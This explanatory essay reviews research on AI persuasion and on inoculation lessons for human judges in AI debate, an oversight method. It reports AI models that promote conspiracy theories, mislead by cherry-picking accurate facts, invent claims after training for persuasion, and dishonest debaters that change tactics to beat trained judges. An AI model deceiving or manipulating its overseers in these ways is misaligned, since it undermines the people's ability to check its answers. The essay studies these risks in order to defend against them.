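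Truth had no consistent advantage when the AI was free to lie. Claude was better at promoting the theories, Gemini was better at rebutting them, and GPT-4o was about equally effective at both. In a seventh set-up, GPT-5.2 usually refused to promote the theory when told to, or argued against it instead, so belief fell by 14 points. Rebuttal did produce more large shifts in belief. In the first experiment, 16% of people moved at least 40 points when the AI argued against the theory, compared with 7% when it argued in favour.

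Telling GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments made it roughly two thirds less effective at promoting conspiracy theories, partly because it sometimes argued against the theory instead. It still raised belief slightly by choosing suggestive facts and leaving out the context. Checking each claim separately would not expose this kind of argument, so a course that teaches judges only to look for false statements would not help them resist it.

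People's own impressions were little help, since in the first two experiments they rated the arguments for the conspiracy theories as stronger and more informative than the arguments against. Susceptibility also varied widely. Costello and colleagues added together how far the AI could move people in each direction. The estimated total was 39.1 points for the most easily moved quarter of participants and 17.5 for the least easily moved quarter. People who trusted AI more were easier to move in both directions.

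A second conversation, in which an AI corrected the false claims, more than undid the damage. In the first experiment, belief ended up 5.8 points below where it had started. This supports the idea that an opponent can repair what a liar has done, but the researchers told participants before the correction that the first AI might have used false information. No debater has that advantage, because both sides accuse each other and the judge has to work out which accusation to believe.

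### Attackers that had not practised

In all three studies, the persuaders were AI models following written instructions. Unlike a debater in training, none of them had learned from judges' verdicts which arguments work. Liu and colleagues screened their debates on AI judges, but they kept any debate that changed at least one of six verdicts. Manipulation could therefore move judges by more than the 8.6 points they reported.

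Optimising an AI model for persuasion can considerably increase how far it shifts people's opinions. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, ran political conversations between AI models and 76,977 people in the UK. They trained one model to predict how far a reply would change someone's mind, then had a second model write at least twelve replies at each turn and send the one with the highest prediction. For a small open model, this raised the average change in opinion from about 6 percentage points to about 9. For the leading commercial models of the time, the gain was less than one point. Across the study, the methods that made the models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate.

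Reinforcement learning, the kind of training that debate would use, can make a model invent more claims. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026), researchers rewarded small models only for changing a simulated listener's beliefs. Against a stubborn listener, one model's average effect on belief rose from 0.49 to 0.86. In one set of tests, invented claims rose from about one per conversation to more than six after 100 training steps, although nobody had told the persuader to make things up. The listeners were AI models, so people might have caught some of the inventions.

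## How does inoculation work, and how long does it protect?

In the early 1960s, the American psychologist William McGuire looked for ways to make people harder to persuade, using vaccines as his model. A vaccine exposes the body to a weakened virus so that the body can prepare for the real one. McGuire proposed that a weakened argument against a belief, presented with its refutation, would similarly prepare people for stronger arguments. Modern prebunking grew out of his experiments. In those experiments, the protection didn't always extend to arguments that the training had left out, which matters for debate judges.

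### Attacks on health beliefs

McGuire (1961), in *The Effectiveness of Supportive and Refutational Defenses in Immunizing and Restoring Beliefs*, tested 168 students on four *cultural truisms*. These are beliefs so widely shared that people have rarely heard them challenged, such as the belief that everyone should brush their teeth after every meal. McGuire expected students to hold these beliefs confidently but defend them badly, because they had never needed to defend them.

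The students thought they were taking a test of analytical thinking that asked them to underline the main point of each passage. Some passages defended a truism. A *supportive* defence gave two reasons for the belief, while a *refutational* defence described two objections and explained what was wrong with them. Other passages attacked the truism with two objections at full strength. These were sometimes the objections the student had just seen refuted and sometimes a new pair. Afterwards, students rated their belief from 1 to 15.

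Without any defence or attack, students rated the truisms 12.44 on average. An attack with no defence lowered this to 9.94. With a defence before the attack, belief ended up here:

| Defence | Attack used the refuted objections | Attack used new objections |
|---|---|---|
| Supportive only | – | 10.54 |
| Refutational only | 12.16 | 9.96 |
| Both | 11.51 | 11.25 |

Refuting an objection in advance protected the belief almost completely against that objection but not at all against the others. An attacker who knew which objections had been refuted could have cancelled the benefit by switching to the other pair of objections, which was no stronger on average.

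Students who read both kinds of defence did much better against new objections. McGuire argued that the refutation made them realise their belief was open to attack, which gave them a reason to take in the supporting material. On its own, the supportive defence raised belief to 13.48, more than any other defence, but gave little protection against the later attack. A judge's confidence straight after a course may be an equally poor sign of how well the judge will resist manipulative arguments.

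The order of the defence and the attack made little difference. Students who read the refutation after the attack ended up at 12.31. In a debate, an honest opponent can provide such a refutation immediately.

McGuire suspected that students needed time to think of their own defences against new objections. *Resistance to Persuasion* (Vinson, 1978), a thesis that reviews the early research, describes an experiment in which he had some students read refutations of objections to a belief, then waited a week before attacking it with different objections. The attack alone cut belief from 13.23 to 5.73, but students who had read the refutations ended at 8.70. The refutations therefore prevented about 40% of the drop, though they addressed none of the attack's arguments. These students also found the attack less credible, perhaps because seeing some objections fail had made them doubt the rest.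 Such doubt is useful when the belief is true, but it could work just as well against sound objections.

McGuire also compared reading refutations with writing them. When the attack used the objections from the lesson, reading worked better. Students who had read refutations ended at 11.1 to 11.5, compared with 9.2 to 9.5 for those who had written their own and 6.6 for those with no defence. But when the attack used new objections, writing worked better. McGuire thought reading gave students good answers to particular objections, while writing left them with more reason to look for their own answers. Someone who tested a course for judges only on the arguments it taught could easily choose the worse method for resisting an attacker that changes its arguments.

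The original reports gave too few statistics to calculate the size of the effects. In *Sixty Years Later*, Fransen, Mollen and colleagues (2023) repeated the first experiment with 679 students at Dutch universities, using one truism about antibiotics and one about investing in education. Two to seven days after the lesson, an attack lowered belief by 1.40 points among students who had read refutations, 2.40 among those who had read supporting arguments and 2.22 among those who had read neither. Inoculation reduced the loss of belief by a little over a third compared with no lesson. For antibiotics alone, this advantage was not statistically significant.

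Fransen and colleagues also had trouble finding truisms. In a pilot test, students gave none of McGuire's original truisms an average rating of 13 or more. Refutation may work better than support only for beliefs that people have never had to defend. Vinson describes a 1978 experiment by Pryor and Steinfatt in which supportive messages worked as well as refutations at protecting beliefs that people held strongly but no longer took for granted. The Dutch students, however, got no such benefit from supportive messages. A judge reading about an unfamiliar technical question will rarely hold any belief about it that resembles a truism.

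### Threat and refutational preemption

Psychologists usually explain inoculation by two parts, *threat* and *refutational preemption*. Threat means making people realise that someone could change their mind, which gives them a motive to prepare. A lesson can do this by warning that an attack is coming or by mentioning an objection that people didn't expect. Refutational preemption means giving people likely objections and the answers to them.

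McGuire and Demetrios Papageorgis tested an open warning in 1962. According to Vinson, belief after the attack averaged 11.67 among students who had received the warning and 10.93 among those who hadn't, and the whole difference came from students with supportive defences. The warning added nothing for students who had read refutations, presumably because the objections had already alerted them.

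Debate judges are in much the same position as those students. They already know that the debaters disagree and that at least one is wrong, so another warning may add little. The refutations in a lesson are probably more useful to them.

### A claim or a technique?

McGuire inoculated people against attacks on a particular belief. Much of today's prebunking instead teaches people about a manipulation technique, such as scapegoating, that could appear in an argument on any subject. In the encrypted passwords example, a lesson about the claim would explain in advance that a strong cipher doesn't help if a thief can also take the key. A lesson about the technique would explain how a false dilemma works, perhaps with an example about school budgets.

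Debate judges need lessons about manipulative techniques rather than refutations of particular claims. Developers want to use debate on questions whose answers they don't know, so they can't prepare refutations of the false answers. Inoculation against a claim also protects whatever a person already believes, true or false. McGuire counted it as a success when a student's belief didn't change, but a judge who starts with the wrong answer needs to change their mind.

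Fransen and colleagues object that teaching people to recognise manipulative techniques doesn't strengthen any belief, and that people may recognise a message as misleading and still let it influence them. It also seems to protect less than inoculation against specific content, which had larger effects in an earlier meta-analysis cited by Maertens, Roozenbeek and colleagues (2025) in *Psychological booster shots targeting memory increase long-term resistance against misinformation*.

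### Games and videos

One widely studied lesson about techniques is Bad News, an online game in which players create and spread misinformation on a simulated social network. It teaches six techniques, including polarisation and conspiratorial reasoning, through humorous examples with obvious flaws. Maertens and colleagues tested it in an experiment with 674 people. Straight after the game, players rated misleading posts 0.78 standard deviations less reliable than non-players did. If the ratings follow a bell curve, about 78% of players were more sceptical of these posts than the average non-player. Some of that gain may be suspicion of posts in general, since the figure covers only misleading ones.

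A video takes less time than a game. In 2022, Jon Roozenbeek and colleagues tested five short videos, on emotional language, incoherence, false dichotomies (also called false dilemmas), scapegoating and personal attacks. Viewers became better at telling manipulative posts from neutral ones, though the researchers had written the posts. The team then ran two of the videos as advertisements on YouTube and, within 24 hours, asked people to identify the technique in a post. *Prebunking misinformation techniques in social media feeds* (van der Linden, Louison-Lavoy and colleagues, 2026) reports that viewers identified the technique correctly about 5 to 10 percentage points more often than people who hadn't seen the advertisement.

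Van der Linden and colleagues found a much larger gain on Instagram. They showed British users aged 18 to 34 a 19-second video that explained emotional manipulation using the fake headline "Yoga linked to terrifying full body cancer". One to ten days later, they showed users another invented headline in a poll and asked which of two answers described how it manipulated readers. In the video group, 59.6% answered correctly, compared with 38.2% of the control group, a gap of 21 points. The gap was 22 points in a second poll five months later, though that poll probably reached different people.

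The size of that gain is uncertain. Guessing would have produced 50% correct answers, so the control group did worse than chance and the video group only about ten points better than chance. The first poll reached 188,137 people in the control group to collect 403 answers, but only 45,285 in the video group, so people in the video group were about four times as likely to respond. The researchers also polled only those in the video group who had watched at least half of the video. These respondents may have been more interested in the subject to begin with, especially as Instagram's advertising system didn't allow full randomisation.

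All these tests asked people directly about manipulation or reliability, but debate judges have to notice tricks without being prompted. Wang, Phillips and colleagues (2025), in *Limited effectiveness of psychological inoculation against misinformation in a social media feed*, placed Roozenbeek's video on emotional language partway through a simulated feed. They recorded which posts people liked and shared, and how long they looked at each one.

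The video made almost no difference when the feed contained real posts. It also did not reduce sharing of emotionally manipulative posts when the feed contained invented posts that used all five techniques. Sharing fell only when the researchers removed the other techniques and left just emotional posts and their neutral counterparts, and then by a small 0.16 standard deviations.

Whether people share a post is a poor guide to how a judge would decide, since people scroll quickly and may share things they don't believe, whereas a judge's task is to evaluate arguments. But a real debate is more like the mixed feed than the simplified one, because a single speech may contain sound evidence, jargon and a false dilemma.

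Inoculation's average gains are modest. *Psychological Inoculation for Credibility Assessment, Sharing Intention, and Discernment of Misinformation*, a meta-analysis of 42 studies, found that inoculation lowered people's credibility ratings of misinformation by 0.36 standard deviations and raised those of real information by 0.20, but had no significant effect on their willingness to share misinformation. *A signal detection theory meta-analysis of psychological inoculation against misinformation* (Simchon, Zipori and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed 33 experiments with 37,025 participants and found that both games and videos improved people's ability to tell credible from manipulative content. Researchers still dispute how much of the benefit comes from better judgement and how much from general suspicion.

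### Forgetting and boosters

To find out how long inoculation lasts, Maertens and colleagues followed people for about a month in a series of experiments with 11,759 participants. These are the differences between people who took a lesson and people who didn't, in standard deviations:

| Lesson | Outcome | Straight after | After 8–9 days | After 29 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text on climate science | Belief about how far scientists agree, after reading a misleading petition | 0.74 | 0.38 | 0.28 |
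| Bad News | Reliability ratings of misleading posts | 0.78 | 0.24, not significant | Not significant |
| Video on emotional language | Telling manipulative posts from neutral ones | 0.30 | – | 0.23 |

The text had the easiest test, because people faced the same misinformation it had refuted. It also strengthened readers' existing belief. People who read it before the petition raised their estimate of scientific agreement from 85% to 92%, while those who read only the petition lowered theirs from 84% to 80%.

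The game's effect may have shrunk without disappearing. Only about 240 people took the nine-day test, and its result is consistent with no benefit, a benefit of half a standard deviation, or anything in between.

Overall, the effects faded fastest at the beginning, as memories do. McGuire, by contrast, had found that protection against objections the lesson didn't cover was stronger after two days than immediately. Maertens and colleagues saw no such build-up and argue that people lose protection mainly because they forget what they learned. In their experiments, people who scored higher on a multiple-choice test about the lesson also resisted misinformation better. But that could be because attentive people both remember more and are harder to mislead.

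The boosters provide a better test because the researchers assigned them at random. About nine days after the video on emotional language, one group saw a new video that explained again how to spot the technique. A second group saw a video that stressed only the danger of misinformation, and a third watched the original again. By day 29, the effect was 0.44 standard deviations with the repeated explanation, 0.26 with the warning, 0.25 with the original video and 0.23 with no booster.

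Repeating the explanation worked best, but better memory may not be the reason. Watching the original video again improved people's memory of the lesson slightly more (by 0.33 standard deviations, compared with 0.27) but added almost nothing to their protection. Among people who had played Bad News, a booster game also improved memory at day 29 but had no significant effect on how they rated misleading posts. The warning video is a weak test of the role of threat because it did not make people more motivated to defend themselves.

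A more recent follow-up is *Countering Antisemitic Manipulation Online* (August 2026) from PERIL, a US lab that studies extremism. It reports two randomised studies with more than 6,000 American adults. In the first, people watched a short video that used Holocaust distortion to illustrate manufactured doubt, the technique of raising misleading questions to undermine settled facts. They then had to recognise the same technique in a post on an unrelated subject.

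Straight after the video, 72% of viewers recognised the manipulation, compared with 43% of people who had seen no video. The figures were 72% and 58% about two weeks later, and 75% and 63% after about four and a half weeks. The gap shrank from 29 points to 12 because people who had seen no video improved by 20 points, while viewers improved by only 3. The repeated tests may have taught people what to look for, or the least attentive participants may have dropped out. Maertens and colleagues also count answering test questions as a kind of booster.

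By the last test, 57% of PERIL's viewers could no longer recall the video, yet they did better than people who had never seen one. This doesn't necessarily contradict the memory explanation, because Maertens and colleagues tested what people remembered of the lesson's content, which people can still know after forgetting where they learned it.

### Tactics outside the lesson

In its second study, PERIL tested videos on three more techniques, again using unrelated posts. Recognition of scapegoating was 73% with a video and 43% without one. For collective blame (blaming a whole group for what some members did), the figures were 87% and 66%. For false causation, which here meant blaming broad social trends on one group, they were 58% and 23%. False causation showed the largest gain, but viewers still missed it 42% of the time, compared with 13% for collective blame. An attacker who could choose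 among the three would do best with false causation, whether or not the audience had seen a video.

Learning to recognise a technique didn't always protect people from it. People who watched the video on collective blame became better at spotting the technique, but they also found the antisemitic claim in the lesson slightly more credible. PERIL found the same problem when it retested the video and when it tried a slightly different script. This supports the objection that people can recognise manipulation and still be influenced by it. It also shows the risk of measuring only recognition in a course for judges, since this video would have looked successful by that measure.

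PERIL describes what viewers learned as a reusable skill, and the results show that people could apply a lesson to new subjects. But each test used the technique the video had taught.

There is much less evidence about tactics that the training didn't cover. Maertens and colleagues say that their video on emotional language also protected people against other techniques, but their main results combine people's answers into one overall score. Wang and colleagues found only weak evidence that the same video changed how people engaged with the four techniques it hadn't covered. McGuire's experiments separated taught from untaught material more clearly, but the untaught material was ordinary objections to a familiar belief, not new manipulation tactics.

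## Does prebunking sharpen judgement or only raise suspicion?

When inoculation lowers people's trust in misleading posts, it may have improved their *discernment*, the ability to tell misleading from sound material, or changed their *response bias*, a general tendency to answer "manipulative" or "false" regardless of the item. Signal detection theory measures the two separately. It grew out of wartime research on radar operators, who had to decide whether a blip was an aircraft or noise.

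### Measuring discernment and bias

The theory starts from two rates. The *hit rate* is the share of manipulative items that a judge calls manipulative. The *false-alarm rate* is the share of honest items that the judge also calls manipulative. From these come one measure of discernment and one of bias:

discernment: d′ = z(hits) − z(false alarms)

response bias: c = −½ [z(hits) + z(false alarms)]

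The function z turns a share into a position on a standard bell curve, so z(0.50) is 0, z(0.75) is 0.67 and z(0.30) is −0.52.

In the standard model, each item gives the judge an impression of how manipulative it is. These impressions form two bell curves of equal width, one for honest items and one for manipulative items, and d′ is the distance between their centres. The judge calls an item manipulative if the impression passes a threshold, and c is the position of that threshold relative to the midpoint between the curves. A negative c means the judge leans towards calling items manipulative.

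Suppose a course changes a judge's answers like this:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Hits | 60% | 75% |
| False alarms | 30% | 45% |
| d′ | 0.78 | 0.80 |
| c | 0.14 | −0.27 |

The judge now catches three quarters of the manipulation, but nearly all the change is in its threshold, and d′ has hardly moved. Its accuracy stays at 65% if half the items are manipulative, and falls from 69% to 57% if only one in ten is.

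Many studies ask for ratings on a scale instead of a yes or no. Researchers can then treat each point on the scale as a possible threshold, plot the resulting pairs of rates as a curve, and measure the *area under the curve* (AUC). The AUC is the chance that someone gives a randomly picked true item a better rating than a randomly picked false one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discernment gives 1.

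### The case against the games

*Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News* (Modirrousta-Galian and Higham, 2023) applied this method to data from five earlier papers. Those papers had tested Bad News and Go Viral!, a shorter game about COVID-19 misinformation, mostly by comparing average ratings. One had not reported the ratings of true items, and another had left them out of its main analysis.

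These are some of the results, with later tests averaged where there were several. The bias measure here runs from −1 to 1, and higher values mean a stronger tendency to call everything false:

| Game | Players | AUC before | AUC after | Bias before | Bias after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad News | 96 | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.07 | 0.24 |
| Tetris, same experiment | 102 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.07 |
| Bad News | 13,564 | 0.88 | 0.91 | −0.09 | 0.04 |
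| Go Viral! | 151 | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.05 | 0.21 |
| Tetris, same experiment | 235 | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.08 | 0.11 |

Bias rose clearly after both inoculation games. Discernment rose a little or not at all, and in the Go Viral! experiment it rose almost as much among people who played Tetris instead.

The gain in the very large Bad News sample is hard to interpret. The researchers had invented the false headlines, while the two true ones had received extensive news coverage. In *Re-Examining the Bad News Game*, Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham point out that players already gave those two headlines nearly the highest possible ratings. General suspicion would mostly have affected the doubtful headlines, all of which were false.

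New data from another laboratory showed the same pattern. One of the original experiments had used 18 false tweets and only three true ones, so a player who called everything false would have been right 86% of the time. In *Mixed News about the Bad News Game*, Graham, Skov and colleagues (2023) had four teams of psychology students repeat the experiment with 24 false tweets and eight true ones. Across 353 participants, the game lowered belief in the false tweets by 0.58 standard deviations and in the true ones by 0.51. Discernment, as measured by AUC, didn't change, and the data were about eight times more likely if the game had no effect on it than if it had one.

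The best result for the Bad News game came from 1,002 people in India, whose discernment improved by 0.45 standard deviations. Everyone saw one set of headlines before the game and another after it, so the second set may have been easier. Seabrooke and colleagues gave the same headlines to 150 Indian participants and swapped the two sets for about half of them. Their discernment, measured by AUC, averaged 0.73 before the game and 0.72 after. Order can't fully explain the original gain, because people who saw the headlines in the original order didn't improve either. However, 150 people are too few to rule out a small gain.

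The problem extends beyond games. In *Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism*, Hoes, Aitken, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested fact-checks, media literacy tips and news coverage of misinformation on 6,127 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong. All three reduced belief in both false and factual claims. None of them is inoculation in the strict sense, but a course for judges would probably include something like the media literacy tips.

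Seabrooke and colleagues suggest some reasons why Bad News might fail to sharpen judgement. It focuses on spotting misinformation and teaches little about what reliable news looks like. Its warning signs may also be unreliable, since reputable newspapers publish polarised coverage too. This second problem would also apply to debate, where honest speakers use rhetoric too.

### Adding feedback

Some of the games' developers responded to the criticism by changing the games. In *Feedback Exercises Boost Discernment of Misinformation for Gamified Inoculation Interventions* (Leder, Schellinger and colleagues, 2024), players finished by judging a few headlines and learning whether they were right. In one version, anyone who called a real headline misleading got a warning against being too suspicious, which included the line "sometimes a headline is just a headline".

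The researchers tested this in two live games, Bad News and Harmony Square, a similar game about election interference. The table shows how average reliability ratings changed on a seven-point scale:

| | Misleading items | Real items | Gap between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmony Square | −0.38 | −0.36 | +0.02 |
| Harmony Square with feedback | −0.19 | +0.77 | +0.96 |
| Bad News | −0.37 | −0.27 | +0.10 |
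| Bad News with feedback | −0.26 | +0.20 | +0.46 |

In the developers' own results, players of Harmony Square who got no feedback lost about as much trust in real posts as in misleading ones, which is similar to what the developers' critics found. Players who got feedback trusted real posts more than before, but they became slightly less sceptical of misleading posts than players who got none.

These comparisons weren't randomised. The developers switched the feedback on for some weeks and off for others, so different kinds of people may have played with and without it. But they randomly assigned 191 participants in a separate experiment. A week after playing Bad News, those who had received feedback rated misleading posts 0.56 standard deviations lower, and real posts 1.03 higher, than those who had only played the game, after adjusting for their earlier ratings.

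A second randomised experiment compared three kinds of feedback. All three raised trust in real news. Telling players only whether they were right also lowered their ratings of misleading posts, compared with the game alone. Asking them to name the manipulation technique as well had no clear effect on those ratings. Leder and colleagues suspect that looking for the technique distracted people from deciding whether the post was reliable. A debate judge with a checklist of fallacies could easily be distracted in the same way.

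The size of the benefit depends on the measure. For Bad News with feedback, the gap between ratings of true and false items grew by 0.30 standard deviations, but the AUC rose by only 0.06. People can widen the gap by using the ends of the scale more often, without getting better at ranking true items above false ones, and the AUC measures only that ranking. Leder and colleagues saw the largest effects in their second experiment when the feedback displayed 1 or 7 as the correct rating, which fits this explanation. The AUC increase is more relevant to debate judges because they have to rank the sides correctly to pick a winner.

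Seabrooke and colleagues call the gains from feedback negligible. That is fair for two of the three Bad News tests, where the AUC rose by 0.06, but a little harsh for the third, where it rose by 0.19. Their description also leaves out Harmony Square, where the AUC rose by 0.39. No group received feedback without a game, so the feedback exercise alone may have produced most of the gain.

Leder and colleagues also argue that critics exaggerate the harm. If a true headline's rating falls from 6.5 to 6 on a seven-point scale, people still believe it. This seems right for ordinary news readers, but a debate can be close enough that taking half a point from one side would change the verdict.

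### Two meta-analyses that disagree

The broadest reply was a meta-analysis of 33 experiments by Simchon and colleagues, which covered far more data than the 2023 critique. It found better discernment and no increase in response bias, so on this evidence people had not become more suspicious overall.

The psychologist Tom Stafford writes in *Helping people spot misinformation* that the results of 33 experiments moved him back towards thinking inoculation works. His one reservation is that all 33 came from the inoculation researchers' own extended group. If the experiments share a flaw, such as false items with unrealistically obvious warning signs, adding more experiments like them won't remove it. People could become much better at telling such items from true ones but gain little protection against a capable liar.

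Another meta-analysis reached nearly the opposite conclusion. *The Impact of Prebunking Interventions Against Misinformation on Discrimination Ability and Criterion*, a preprint covering 30 experiments and 30,530 people, found that inoculation and media literacy lessons made people more sceptical of information in general but no better at telling true from false. Despite the large total, its evidence on inoculation is limited. According to its supplement, only 729 people in the main analysis had received inoculation, and 2,711 in an extended analysis. It also found no benefit from feedback, but only 57 people had received feedback alone.

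Paying people for correct answers did improve their discernment in that analysis, and it didn't make them more suspicious. Some of what looks like a lack of skill may therefore be a lack of effort. Developers can easily add a bonus for correct verdicts to practice debates with known answers, but they can't pay it on questions nobody can check.

The two camps disagree less than their headline conclusions suggest. Both have data in which playing Bad News or Harmony Square without feedback mostly increased suspicion. There is reasonable evidence that adding feedback fixes the loss of trust in true items, and weaker evidence that it makes players usefully better at ranking true items above false ones. Simchon and colleagues make a respectable case that inoculation improves discernment on average. The field still lacks a large test by an independent group, with equal numbers of realistic true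 and false items, and preferably with false items written by someone trying to fool people who have had the training.

### When both sides are suspect

General suspicion matters less in a debate than on social media, because a debate judge has to choose a side, while a reader can reject every post. If a course makes both debaters seem more manipulative by the same amount, the comparison between them stays the same.

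The standard model shows this exactly. Suppose the judge forms an impression of how manipulative each debater is, and votes for the one who seems less so. On average, the dishonest debater's score is higher by d′. Each score varies with a standard deviation of 1, so if they vary independently, the difference between them has a standard deviation of √2. The chance that the judge votes for the honest debater is therefore:

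accuracy = Φ(d′/√2)

Φ is the inverse of z and turns a position on the bell curve back into a share. In the worked example, accuracy is about 71% both before and after the course. The threshold c doesn't appear in the formula. In this model accuracy also equals the AUC, so the rise from 0.73 to 0.75 among the 96 Bad News players would mean two more correct verdicts in every hundred debates.

Consultancy offers no such protection, because the judge hears only one AI and can reject what it says. With the rates in the example, an honest consultant's success rate would fall from 70% to 55% and a dishonest one's from 40% to 25%. The gap would stay at 30 points, but the judge would reject many more right answers.

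Even in a debate, suspicion may do harm that the formula leaves out. A judge who believes neither side still has to vote, and may fall back on what they believed beforehand. That would be a poor guide on the topics Carro and colleagues chose, where about half the judges started with a false belief.

### When the honest side uses a suspect technique

Suspicion stops cancelling out when it falls on one debater more than the other. Suppose a course teaches judges to distrust technical language, so that any speech containing it seems more manipulative by 0.4 standard deviations. This is about as far as the threshold moved in the worked example. With d′ at 0.80, the results would be:

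| Who uses technical language | Judge's accuracy |
|---|---|
| Both debaters or neither | 71% |
| Only the dishonest debater | 80% |
| Only the honest debater | 61% |

If honest and dishonest debaters are equally likely to be the only one using technical language, the lesson's gains and losses roughly cancel. The lesson helps only if dishonest debaters use such language more often. That may be true when the course begins, but a dishonest debater can drop the jargon as soon as it stops winning, while an honest debater explaining a flaw in a cipher may still need it.

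Even without training, people seem less inclined to agree with true claims that are worded persuasively. In *Understanding the impact of persuasion techniques in climate change mis- and disinformation* (Nohlen and colleagues, November 2026), 5,121 people in Germany, France, Ireland, Italy and Poland read true and false statements about climate change. The researchers tested seven persuasion techniques, including loaded language, name-calling, sowing doubt and appeals to popularity. Overall, the techniques lowered agreement, mainly with the true claims.

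The effect on false claims depended on the technique. Name-calling and clichés that shut down discussion reduced agreement with both true and false claims. Appeals to authority and false dilemmas are the most worrying of the seven techniques for debate, because they raised agreement with false claims relative to true ones. People with extreme views on climate change were more easily influenced.

An honest debater facing readers like these would do best to argue plainly. The detective-story experiment by Liu and colleagues suggests otherwise, because the tactics won votes for the true accuser about as often as for the false one. The two studies aren't easy to reconcile, but their participants had different tasks. Nohlen and colleagues measured agreement with statements on a familiar subject, while Liu's judges had to choose between two strangers' accounts of a crime they knew nothing about.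 Judges in real debates will often be closer to the position of Liu's judges. If so, a course that teaches judges to penalise these tactics will sometimes lead them to vote against the debater who is right.

An honest debater can't always speak plainly, either. Citing a recognised expert body is an appeal to authority, but it may be the best evidence a layperson can use. Some dilemmas are also real. In the encrypted passwords example, the honest debater could fairly say that either the key is on the same server as the data or it isn't. A judge who has learned only to distrust "either-or" arguments might count this against the honest side. A better lesson would pair that argument with the dishonest debater's false dilemma about the strength of the cipher, and have the judge check each for a third option that the speaker left out.

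## Do such lessons hold against an AI that argues back?

Researchers tested most inoculation lessons with headlines, posts and essays, which don't change in response to the reader. If the judge may ask questions, a dishonest debater can answer objections, fit its argument to what the judge has revealed, and try another approach if the first fails. In the encrypted passwords example, a judge who has learned about false dilemmas might ask whether there is a third possibility. The debater could then drop the dilemma and talk about the company's spotless security record.

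It isn't clear how much conversation adds to an AI's persuasiveness. *How generative artificial intelligence is upending theories of political persuasion* (Petrova, 2026) describes research in which customised messages and longer conversations with a bot worked no better than a single basic argument. Conversation may matter more against trained people, who are likely to raise more objections.

An AI that follows fixed instructions can adjust to one person during a conversation, but unlike a debater in training, it carries nothing over to the next.

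### A game about training a language model

*Train Yourself as an LLM* (Fan, Ge and colleagues, 2026) tested a lesson against AI agents that hold a conversation. The lesson, LLMimic, is a game of about 15 minutes in which the player takes the role of a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, and goes through its training.

In the first stage, the player predicts the next word of a text from a list that shows each word's probability. In the second, the player imitates example answers, including persuasive messages about losing weight. One example treats New York as a former US capital, so the game counts "New York" as the right answer when it asks for the capital. This shows how faulty training data produces false statements. In the last stage, the player chooses whichever of two replies a scoring model ranks higher, and sees that emotional or personalised replies can win. The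 game explains how AI becomes persuasive, but doesn't teach people to refute particular arguments.

The 274 American participants either played the game or watched an 11-minute video on the history of AI. Each then talked to one of three AI agents. The first asked for a donation to the charity Save the Children, the second tried to get money by any means, and the third recommended New York hotels while favouring some that the researchers had marked for promotion. All the money was imaginary. The table shows how often the agents succeeded:

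| Scenario | After the video | After LLMimic |
|---|---|---|
| Charity donation | 75.9% | 69.2% |
| Money solicitation | 32.4% | 26.2% |
| Hotel recommendation | 60.0% | 44.7% |
| All three | 59.4% | 48.2% |

After adjusting for the scenario and people's backgrounds, Fan and colleagues estimate that the game lowered the odds of persuasion by 42% (odds ratio 0.58, p = .045). Odds are successes divided by failures, so a 42% drop in the odds means a smaller percentage drop in the success rate. In the raw figures, the agents' success rate fell by 11 percentage points, or about a fifth.

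The evidence for even this effect is weak. The 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio runs from 0.34 to 0.99, where 1 would mean no effect. A simple comparison of the two overall percentages gives a p-value of about .06, and none of the three scenarios showed a significant drop by itself. A study needs about 310 people in each group to detect a drop of this size reliably, and this one had 133 and 141.

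It is also unclear why the game would help. Players rated their own understanding of AI higher than viewers rated theirs, but people who rated themselves higher were no harder to persuade. Players and viewers gave similar answers when asked whether they notice AI influencing their everyday decisions.

### Did players resist the right requests?

The game reduced the success of the charity appeal by 6.7 points and that of the money solicitation by 6.2, so players seem to have become more resistant to both legitimate and manipulative requests. Fan and colleagues acknowledge this as a possible limitation.

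They also see signs of discernment, and the amounts people paid offer some support. Counting those who paid nothing as zero, viewers gave the charity an average of about $47 and players $50, while viewers paid the solicitor an average of $20 and players $11. But only 11 people in each group paid the solicitor anything, and the money was imaginary, which made it easy to be generous.

The hotel results are weak evidence about discernment because the researchers had balanced the promoted hotels with the others on price, location and ratings, so following the recommendation was not a mistake. Players followed it less often than viewers, yet rated the agent as more persuasive and more truthful. The researchers measured "truthfulness" by asking participants whether they had enough information to decide, and a dishonest agent could also make people feel that they did.

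The agents had some room to adapt. Fan and colleagues gave them participants' demographic details for personalisation, and told the hotel agent to vary its strategies and let it switch between up to three promoted hotels. But players and viewers faced agents with the same instructions, and the researchers did not search for arguments that work on people who have played the game. An agent tuned to persuade those people might begin by admitting that AI can be biased, then present its candour as a reason to trust it.

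An attacker searching for such arguments would also need realistic targets. OpenAI had reported success rates of up to 57% for the money solicitation when an AI model played the target, compared with 32.4% among untrained people here. Practising on AI models may therefore give an attacker a poor idea of what works on humans.

### Chatbots that teach

Two other research teams used conversation to teach the lesson. In *Conversational Inoculation to Enhance Resistance to Misinformation*, Szabó, Yang and colleagues (2026) built a chatbot that poses as someone who believes a misconception, such as the idea that daily brushing harms tooth enamel. The chatbot then prompts the user to find evidence against the claim.

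The 61 participants each worked through four topics. They discussed one with the chatbot, read a supportive essay on another, wrote refutations for a third and had no lesson on the fourth. Straight after each lesson, they read a persuasive false essay on the same topic. The researchers used a 15-point scale to measure how far this essay lowered their certainty about the truth.

Certainty fell by 0.50 points after the chatbot lesson, 1.62 after writing, 1.80 after reading and 2.18 with no lesson. In a direct comparison, the drop was significantly smaller after the chatbot lesson than with no lesson, but the four conditions did not differ significantly in an overall test (p = .09). In a model that allowed for differences between people and topics, the chatbot lesson's advantage over no lesson shrank to 0.32 points and was no longer significant.

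From the start of the lesson to the end of the attack, the order is reversed, with certainty falling by 1.35 points with the chatbot and only 0.54 with the supportive essay. These figures are inconsistent with the earlier ones, presumably because the researchers removed outliers separately for each comparison. Results that depend this much on a few people can't show which method is best.

Szabó and colleagues noticed that the chatbot's helpfulness made its attacks on users' beliefs less threatening. They suggest using two chatbots, one to attack the belief and one to help the user defend it.

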